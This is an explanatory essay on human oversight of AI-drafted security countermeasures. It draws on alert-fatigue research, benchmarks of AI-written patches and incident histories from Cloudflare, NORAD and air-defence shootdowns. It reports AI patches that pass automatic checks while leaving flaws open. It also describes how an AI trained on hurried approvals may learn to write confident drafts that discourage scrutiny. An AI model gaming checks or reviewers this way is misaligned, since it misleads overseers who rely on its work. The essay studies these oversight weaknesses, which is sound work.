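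Researchers who study medication alerts have the same difficulty. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, as the number of alerts. They argue that doctors too tired to read alerts would override every kind at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, the rates varied a good deal. Inappropriate overrides were most common for alerts about drug interactions, but those weren't the alerts doctors overrode most often. Doctors may have read those alerts and misjudged them, in which case showing fewer alerts wouldn't help much.

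Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a large, lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with the same people's earlier record. To do this for countermeasures, an organisation would have to find out which approvals were right, either by investigating afterwards or by running seeded tests.

### Whether a rare emergency gets full attention

A hospital group might go a year without a serious attack, so its engineers won't see hundreds of drafted countermeasures. Such rare requests may not cause fatigue. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they were introduced and found no steady decline in how often clinicians accepted them. Clinicians accepted reminders less often when they received many at once or had seen the same ones before. Neither condition applies to an emergency draft that arrives on its own.

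A rare request doesn't necessarily stand out if it looks like all the others. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test appeared only once per session, in the same kind of box as the harmless ones, and most testers approved it. Something similar may happen with medication alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that software at a Belgian hospital warned of a "very severe" interaction 38,409 times in two years, less than once per hundred prescriptions, and that doctors overrode 88.2 per cent of these warnings. Many of those doctors may have had good reasons, such as a plan to monitor the patient, but the label wasn't enough to make them change the prescription.

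Making serious requests look and behave differently might help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The system stopped 96.9 per cent of the faulty prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2 per cent at the warning level and 1 per cent at the reminder level. Part of the difference may be due to doctors being unable to bypass a mandatory alert easily, and not only to how much attention they paid. Forcing people to stop can also do harm. One of the 69 studies in the review tested an alert that was almost impossible to override, and it delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

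The duty engineer should therefore receive a drafted countermeasure through a channel used for nothing else, such as a phone call followed by a dedicated screen. If it arrives in the same window where the engineer approves software updates all week, the engineer will probably treat it like another update. A separate channel adds almost no delay, unlike an alert that can't be dismissed.

Fatigue can still develop in two ways. Even if drafts are rare, the alarms that come with them may be common, like the false alarms over the backup job. A long attack can also make drafts routine within a single night, which is a reason to hand over to a colleague partway through.

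### Skills that fade between emergencies

Fatigue usually passes after a rest, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing automation also does longer-lasting damage by eroding the abilities the overseer needs. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

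Habitual approval could also affect AI systems that learn from it. A tired or out-of-practice reviewer approves drafts that are confident and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, the next version of the AI will write more drafts of that kind, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. Wen and colleagues' experiment with programs makes this plausible, although their model learned from weak tests rather than tired people.

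The evidence for the loss of skill is suggestive but thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links long use of automated systems to weaker vigilance and a reduced ability to spot abnormalities. They also cite early evidence of reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' own accounts of losing touch with the code they have to review. But writing an essay is very different from checking a firewall rule, and people aren't always good judges of their own decline. A direct test would compare the share of errors the same reviewers catch before and after several months of overseeing an AI agent, but nobody seems to have run one.

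Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also argue that AI is changing too quickly for people to keep up, but their first argument seems stronger. People also need feedback to adapt, and an engineer who sees one emergency draft a year gets very little.

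Loss of skill is therefore probably a bigger danger than fatigue in a rare emergency. Longer gaps between attacks leave the engineer more attentive but less practiced. If an AI has written every firewall change for two years, the engineer may give the 2:10 a.m. draft their full attention and still not remember how to find which machines use the old file-sharing service.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between tasks. They don't offer evidence that this would raise catch rates, but a hospital group could try it with little effort. Once a month, an engineer could pick one old service and trace by hand everything that depends on it. This would keep engineers in practice, and one of them might also find the scanners long before an attack.

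## What goes wrong in machine-drafted and hurried fixes

An alert, well-practised engineer still has to know which mistakes to look for. The best evidence about these mistakes comes from software patches, because researchers can test a patch by attacking the program again. Nobody seems to have tested AI-drafted firewall rules on the same scale.

### Patches that pass the checks and are still wrong

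The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest between systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of them, patched 43, and submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. The average intruder that year needed 29 minutes to reach a second system, so many of these patches would have come too late to stop an attack from spreading. Drafting has probably become faster since, and a two-line firewall rule should take far less time to draft than a patch.

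Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used flaws from the contest to test how often AI-written patches are wrong. They gave two AI agents an input that triggered each flaw and ran each agent three times per flaw. Automatic checks tested whether the patched program still built, whether the input still triggered the flaw, and whether the program passed its functional tests. Two people then examined the patches that had passed. One agent, Claude Code, produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but for 20 of those (38 per cent) none of its patches was right. The same was true of the other agent for 26 of the 57 flaws where its patches passed (46 per cent). Both agents used a language model from early 2025.

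The human review took two person-weeks, or roughly 15 to 45 minutes of expert time per patch, depending on how many of the runs produced a patch to examine. The reviewers weren't under attack. The next table gives examples of the errors they found. The last column is an inference about what might have exposed each error sooner.

| Error | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the symptom | A program gets stuck in an endless loop, and the patch stops it after a fixed number of rounds | Asking why the loop never ended |
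| Closes only part of the gap | The patch hardens a file reader but omits an important security setting | Trying variants of the attack |
| Changes normal behaviour | An image converter gets the colours wrong along edges | Comparing results on ordinary files before and after |
| Adds a new fault | The patch deletes a line that released memory, so the program slowly uses more of it | Reading what the patch removes |
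| Lacks specialist knowledge | The patch trusts the length that a network packet gives for itself | Asking someone who knows the protocol |

The hospital group's draft changes normal behaviour because it blocks the radiologists' images along with the malware. An engineer who checked only whether the draft mistook a symptom for the cause, or whether it missed variants of the attack, would find nothing wrong with it.

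### Newer agents and stricter tests

Newer agents are much better at stopping the attack they have seen. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks, and the best three stopped the supplied attack in more than 97 per cent of them. The rate fell to between 75 and 82 per cent when the researchers tried related attacks as well, and to about half when they also checked that the program still behaved properly on harmless inputs. The tasks were harder than average because the researchers chose flaws that did not originate where the program crashed.

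One of their examples involves mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes failed to do this with exactly 15. When the program ran, mruby treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed. The agent's patch added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still made the mistake. If the first argument was a list, mruby would use the wrong arguments and give a wrong answer without reporting an error. A hurried reviewer would probably think that a tidy check at the exact place named in the crash report was a good fix.

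A second AI can look for such gaps by attacking the patch. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one AI patched a program and another searched for a new way to exploit the same flaw, succeeding in 41 per cent of runs. Turning each new attack into a further requirement for the patch raised the share of hidden test attacks blocked to 84.7 per cent, from 78.1 per cent for a single attempt by Claude Code.

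People leave the same kind of gap. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a widely used code library, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its own folder. Their fix checked that each file's path began with the folder's path. But if the folder was "/tmp/x/target", a file in "/tmp/x/target_EVIL" also passed, because its path begins with the same characters. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

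Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, found far fewer failures. Of 3,175 AI-written patches that passed basic checks, they confirmed a remaining or new security flaw in 95, or 3 per cent. The tasks were all in Python. People examined only the patches that an automatic screen had flagged, so the count excludes any flaws the screen missed.

Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of bad drafts. If 3 per cent of drafts were harmful instead of 5, the break-even catch rate in the invented hospital example would rise from 29.5 to 49.5 per cent. If half were harmful, it would be only 2.5 per cent, so almost any reviewer would be better than none. But at that rate the engineer should reject drafts by default, since approving one would lose 50 units on average and rejecting it only 5.

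The benchmark figures probably overstate the share of drafts that would be harmful in an emergency. A patch that blocks only tonight's attack may still leave the hospitals better off, and it counts as sound if it does. The mruby patch would be a poor permanent repair, but it might be a decent one until Monday, as long as somebody knows the cause is still there.

### 1Password's 6,080 patches

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) is closer to a real emergency in one respect: it used flaws so recent that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The company had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome. Each flaw needed changes in several places. It then excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. The table combines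 the paper's results with a breakdown from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new flaw | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new flaw | 2.2% |

Together, the last three outcomes account for 53.9 per cent of the patches (the rows don't add up exactly because of rounding).

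More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile: they blocked access to the dangerous code but left it in place. Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI features to Java programs, had a flaw that let a user's text reach an evaluator, a component that carries out instructions written as short expressions. Both models often wrote patches that neutralised certain characters in the text before it reached the evaluator. This blocks the known attack, but an attacker who finds a way to write instructions without those characters can still use the evaluator. The right fix is to replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't carry out dangerous instructions.

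A reviewer who tested the Spring AI patch against the known attack would see the patch work. To find the weakness, the reviewer would have to ask whether the user's text can still reach the evaluator. An engineer could ask that within ten minutes, but only if they knew that the evaluator was the cause.

Wrong guidance about the cause of a flaw also led to worse patches. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models fixed the flaw in 65.0 per cent of attempts with accurate guidance, 50.4 per cent with none and 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. They often followed wrong guidance even when the results of running the program contradicted it. An engineer who hurriedly tells an AI where the problem is may therefore get a worse draft than one who gives no guidance.

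1Password sells security products, and it used the study to launch a research unit, so it benefits from attention to the problem. It has published the patches and its software for others to check. It acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default tool settings may have reduced the models' performance.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, raises a more basic objection. The two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades agreed with human review only 65.9 per cent of the time. For the Linux flaw, the official fix that served as the answer key contained a bug of its own. The models repeated that bug in 248 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24. The post accuses the company of exaggerating for profit, but the grading errors it describes made the patches look better than they were.

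The post also points out that the study doesn't compare the models with people. For the two flaws where a comparison is possible, the first human fix was also faulty. The 26.0 per cent is therefore a rough figure for two models on six difficult flaws, and it doesn't show that engineers would have done better.

CyberScoop noted that stronger models already existed when the study came out. Shen and colleagues found that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, still patched the crash location in 64 per cent of the cases where the human developers had made their fix somewhere else.

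The hospital group's draft is more like an AI-written plan for containing a break-in than like a patch. *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated break-ins, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.0 for detection but 65.7 for its response plans. So an engineer should not treat a correct account of the attack as evidence that the countermeasure is right.

### Cloudflare's 25 minutes

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many of the world's websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers caused an outage with a change they made while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages. A reviewer would have faced much the same problem if an AI had drafted the change.

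Cloudflare's filter reads part of each web request to look for attacks. Engineers were gradually increasing that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size (Cloudflare, 2025). Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through a system that updates every server within seconds.

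| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers switched off the testing tool, and errors began |
| 08:48 | The change had reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts went off, and Cloudflare declared an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reversed the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic was back to normal |

The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic, and nearly every request to their sites failed.

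To switch off the tool, the engineers used a "killswitch", which disables a single filtering rule. They had used it several times before and followed the standard procedure. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking a request, but this one had the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules and then collects the results. Nobody had used the killswitch on an "execute" rule before. The killswitch correctly skipped the second set of rules, but the next piece of code still tried to collect their results and failed because there were none.

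The fault had gone unnoticed in the code for years, and a reviewer with ten minutes would almost certainly not have found it by reading the code. The change looked about as safe as an emergency change can, because it was small, followed an established procedure, and concerned a tool that no customer used.

The reviewer could still have asked whether anyone had used the killswitch on this kind of rule before. The answer would have been a reason to try the change on one server first. Every ordinary request to an affected site failed, so a single test request would have revealed the problem, as long as the server ran the right set of rules and the older of Cloudflare's two systems, the only one with the fault. A short wait would probably have done little harm, since the change didn't itself protect anyone from the React flaw.

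### Making a wrong approval cheaper

Before the outage, Cloudflare used gradual rollouts to limit the damage from bad changes, but only for software. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how new software goes first to the company's own employees and then to a growing share of customers. At each stage, automatic health checks compare measurements such as the error rate with limits the responsible team set in advance. If a check fails, the system restores the old version without waiting for a person. After the outage, the company said it would release configuration changes in the same way.

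People can also reverse a change quickly only if they can reach the controls. Cloudflare's engineers identified the problem soon after it began, but the fix came 21 minutes after the alerts. The company says its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. The hospital group's five-minute undo could fail for the same reason if the engineer needs the hospital network to log in to the firewall.

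Suppose the hospital group applied each draft to one hospital for three minutes before extending it to the other four. With invented numbers, a harmful draft might do 20 units of damage if a health check caught it at that stage, and 100 if not. If the check caught 70 per cent of harmful drafts, the average damage from one would fall from 100 units to 44. Averaged over all drafts, including harmless ones, that would prevent 2.8 units of damage per draft, while the three-minute delay would add at most 0.3 in the slow attack and 0.9 in the fastest. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of harmful drafts in ten minutes has a net benefit of about 1.5 units in the slow attack if there is no gradual rollout. If there is one, the same reviewer would prevent only 1.3 units of damage and the ten-minute delay would add about 1.5, so it would be better to apply the draft to the first hospital without waiting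 for review.

A catch rate of 70 per cent is realistic only if the fault shows up quickly. Cloudflare handles so much traffic that its alarms went off within three minutes. If the hospital group's scanners send one set of images every 20 minutes on an average night, a three-minute check has only about a 14 per cent chance of including one. The group would need to watch for an hour to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Sending a test image from each kind of device would work better, though somebody must first remember to include the scanners, just as they must when writing the specification.

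Speed and reversibility suggest different policies. The table is a rough guide inferred from these cases, not a tested rule.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow attack | Apply to one hospital, check, then extend | Review fully before applying |
| Fast attack | Apply everywhere and watch for failures | Do something simpler first, then review |

Unlike a firewall rule, which is usually easy to reverse, wiping an infected server is hard to undo, and a health check afterward can only confirm the loss. A three-minute trial at one hospital also leaves the other four unprotected for too long if an intruder moves on within 27 seconds, as the fastest one on record did.

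Patches for widely used software can also help attackers. Anthropic explains that they can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixes. Attacks used to follow patches slowly. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch that would have stopped it, and 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis took attackers a month or more to exploit. If AI cuts the delay to hours, the last machines updated in a gradual rollout will be exposed to an attack that the earlier updates made easier.

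### Going offline to wait for a fix

A holding action is a simple step that limits harm until a proper fix is ready. Many organisations took one on 21 October 2026. The developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, were about to release emergency fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. There were already reports of attacks.

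Security agencies in several countries advised organisations that couldn't install the fixes immediately to consider going offline (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The Wikimedia Foundation took several systems offline until it could patch them safely, and some people briefly couldn't open parts of Wikipedia. The BBC temporarily limited access to its sites. The UK ordered dozens of official websites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*).

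Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a developer who recommended two less drastic changes to a server's settings for the hours before the fixes came out, one of which turned off a feature that tracks the progress of uploads. The developer had checked both changes against PHP's source code and presented them only as a way to lower the risk. When someone else suggested that turning off the upload feature might be enough, one of PHP's core developers replied, "I sadly know too much," and said the only remedy was to update PHP.

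A reviewer with ten minutes might well have approved the upload setting as a complete fix, because it was short, plausible and based on the source code. The details that would have shown it was incomplete were still secret. Taking the server offline worked even without those details, since an attacker can't reach a disconnected server. Two days later, PHP's developers announced another, less serious flaw. This time they themselves recommended turning off the upload feature until the next routine release, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026). A reviewer couldn't have told from the setting alone that it was inadequate against the first flaw but officially recommended for the second.

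A holding action can also make time for a review that would otherwise be too slow. In the invented example's fastest attack, a ten-minute review results in a net loss of 0.475 per draft. If cutting off the first hospital stopped the spread and caused a loss of 0.1 per minute instead of 0.3, the same review would result in a net gain of 1.525. The holding action has no benefit if the disruption it causes is as bad as the attack.

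A website can often tolerate the disruption, since most readers can wait a few hours for an encyclopedia article. Hospitals can tolerate less, as the trusts that disconnected their own systems during WannaCry discovered. The hospital group should find out in advance what a holding action would disrupt. It could warn staff, cut the first hospital off from the other four for ten minutes on a quiet morning, and write down everything that stops working.

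## Incident reports: missile warnings and air defence

During the Cold War, the US Air Force responded to warnings of Soviet missiles with a holding action. Bomber crews started their engines so that they could take off before the missiles arrived. Starting the engines did not commit anyone to nuclear war, and officers could use the next few minutes to find out whether the warning was true.

People held back in the famous nuclear false alarms, but crews in the famous air defence accidents fired on aircraft that were no threat to them. One explanation is that the people watching for nuclear missiles had independent evidence, which didn't pass through the same computer as the alarm, and their default action if nobody decided in time was to launch nothing. Air defence crews often had no second source of evidence and believed that waiting could kill them. The details of the incidents support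 much of this explanation, but some don't fit it.

### Missiles on the screens at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning system in a way that nobody could later reproduce. Newspapers had reported instead that somebody loaded the wrong tape.

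The same missiles appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers. Both centres also received some data directly from the warning satellites and radars. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Officers at both centres noticed contradictions within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

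Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to be reassuring.

A faulty chip caused a longer alarm on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other centres by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The times below come from the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter.

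| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | Its screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, and the duty officer called a conference |
| 32 | The conference ended |
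| 33 | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

During the conference, the Pentagon's screen also showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed already.

In their report for the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that every command centre had recognised the data as false within minutes. Staff could tell because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers didn't build up as they would in a real attack, and different centres saw different numbers. NORAD's screen showed no missiles, but its staff couldn't see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

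A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the conference had already set the take-off in motion. Three days later, NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration to look for the fault. The false missile warnings came back, and Strategic Air Command started its engines again. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as a prudent step that launched nothing, but the Air Force then told the duty officer that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with the direct data. Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave Carter a Pentagon summary of another change, a permanent telephone line between the centres so that people could overrule a false computer warning sooner.

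Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, went through one of these alarms with no sensor data to look at. According to Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, a military assistant rang Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before he intended to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

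The National Security Archive's account dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the figures on Strategic Air Command's screen add up to 2,220. If that date and Gates's second-hand story are right, officers who could see the sensor data doubted the attack within minutes, while one of the president's closest advisers, who couldn't see the data, believed the attack was real until the third call.

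### Petrov's five missiles and a research rocket

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the night commander of a bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's warning satellites. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) describes how the satellites reported five US missiles, one after another. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed these five. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and his superiors needed some of that time for their own decisions.

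Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war, but accounts differ on how much depended on him. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed this one. Some specialists also say the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, so a confirmed alarm would at most have led to an order to get ready. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says procedures for launching on a warning alone were still in effect in 1995.

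Petrov didn't know how his superiors would react, and nobody can say what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack. Even in the less dramatic version, he contradicted a computer whose designers were proud that it made the assessment instead of a person. But he was only advising his superiors, whereas the duty engineer's sign-off puts the countermeasure into effect.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian officers thought it might be a Trident, a nuclear missile that US submarines carry. The Nuclear Museum quotes a Russian general who said that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight. Norway had announced the launch a month before. That announcement would have settled the question, and somebody in the Russian government presumably had it, but it never reached the warning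 crew.

The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports that officials quickly realised the mistake and stood down, and quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) quotes two experts who disagree with that assessment. Pavel Podvig rated the danger three out of ten and suggested that officials might have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger. The rocket flew for about 20 minutes, so anyone who waited would have learned more about where it was going.

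### The Vincennes and an altitude that nobody checked

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, was flying towards the ship, and didn't answer radio warnings.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain had known about the aircraft for about four of those minutes, while also directing a fight with gunboats. Once the airliner came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

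The crew's first mistake was to identify the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. An operator had used Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that aircraft answer with a code, and had received a military code. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the operator had to move the system's query area by hand and had left it over the airport. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

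In the last half minute before the decision, a crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence could have seen this on his console, but he trusted the report and passed it on. Three other people supported the report, though the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Medical experts thought that stress and fatigue might have led the crew member to misperceive data that didn't fit the expected attack, an error they called "scenario fulfillment".

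The first official account also contained the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, first described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had settled the issue, because an aircraft at the real altitude could still have attacked. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with the captain, argues instead that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart, partly because of a problem with track numbers, and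 that stress was less important. If so, the crew may have read out correct figures for the wrong aircraft.

On either explanation, the ship's computers had the airliner's correct altitude, and the crew acted on a wrong one. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since closer attention to the machine would have helped. The large screens that the captain used couldn't show altitude, and Crowe recommended adding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. At Strategic Air Command in 1980, the same boards showed both the sensor data and the false missile counts, so the contradiction was easy to see.

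### Patriot crews and Hawley's analysis

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot uses a radar, a computer and interceptor missiles to defend against aircraft and missiles. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading directly for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) estimates that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

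The Tornado hadn't answered the battery's IFF query. Its equipment had a fault that the pilot and navigator didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of query. The lack of a reply was therefore weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for every real anti-radiation missile, 100 friendly aircraft flew a path that met the computer's criteria for such a missile, and two of them failed to answer. A battery that fired at every silent track would then hit two friendly aircraft for each missile. The British board of inquiry found the actual criteria much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

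The battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

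Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how an attempt to prevent another such accident contributed to the next one. Commanders wanted a second look before every shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to intercept, its interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

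John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about the kind of trust in the system that later caused trouble. In his account, Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent about the automatic mode, and the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. The training consisted largely of fixed drills, with too few of the difficult cases that teach people to recognise when a system is wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even though the rules require human control.

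Hawley has some stake in this conclusion, because it vindicates his earlier warning. But the British inquiry also named training and firing doctrine as factors, and noted that the crew's training hadn't focused on identifying false alarms. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

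Hawley advises learning from experience where the system deserves trust, and checking more carefully elsewhere. He doesn't argue that people should approve every shot. A crew that tried to might not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on an aircraft carrier. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second interceptor from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

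TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed several times on that deployment, and the people on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had also been unreliable. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before they fired. Calls to cease fire were either not heard or not followed.

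The Navy nevertheless held the captain responsible. The investigation found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that it "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". It also found that he had lost track of what was happening and that his team couldn't help him recover. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the US attack that preceded the Houthi one. If they had helped to plan it, they might have had a better idea of which aircraft would return and when.

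### How well the explanation holds

The next table compares the incidents. Its last column shows only what the equipment or procedures would have done without a further human decision.

| Incident | Time | Evidence that could have exposed the error | If nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Under 6 minutes to reject the warning | Satellites and radars | No retaliation |
| NORAD, 1980 | Minutes to reject it, 33 to stand down | Satellites, radars and conflicting screens | No retaliation, but precautions continued |
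| Petrov, 1983 | Part of a half-hour missile flight | Radars and the small number of missiles | The alarm went to higher levels |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Part of a 20-minute flight | Norway's notice, which the crew didn't have | No retaliation |
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 4 minutes for the captain | Altitude on the crew's own consoles | No shot |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A wider picture of the airspace | Accounts differ |
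| F-18, 2003 | Not stated | Other evidence that the track was false | The system fired once a launcher was ready |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not stated | Working IFF, the data link and calls to cease fire | No shot |

Independent evidence clearly helped at NORAD. If the satellites and radars would miss a real mass attack once in 1,000 times, but would show nothing during a computer fault 99 times in 100, then seeing nothing on them would reduce the odds of a real attack by a factor of 990. Additional reports help this much only if they are independent. On the Vincennes, four people reported a descent, but if three of them were repeating the first, their reports added no evidence.

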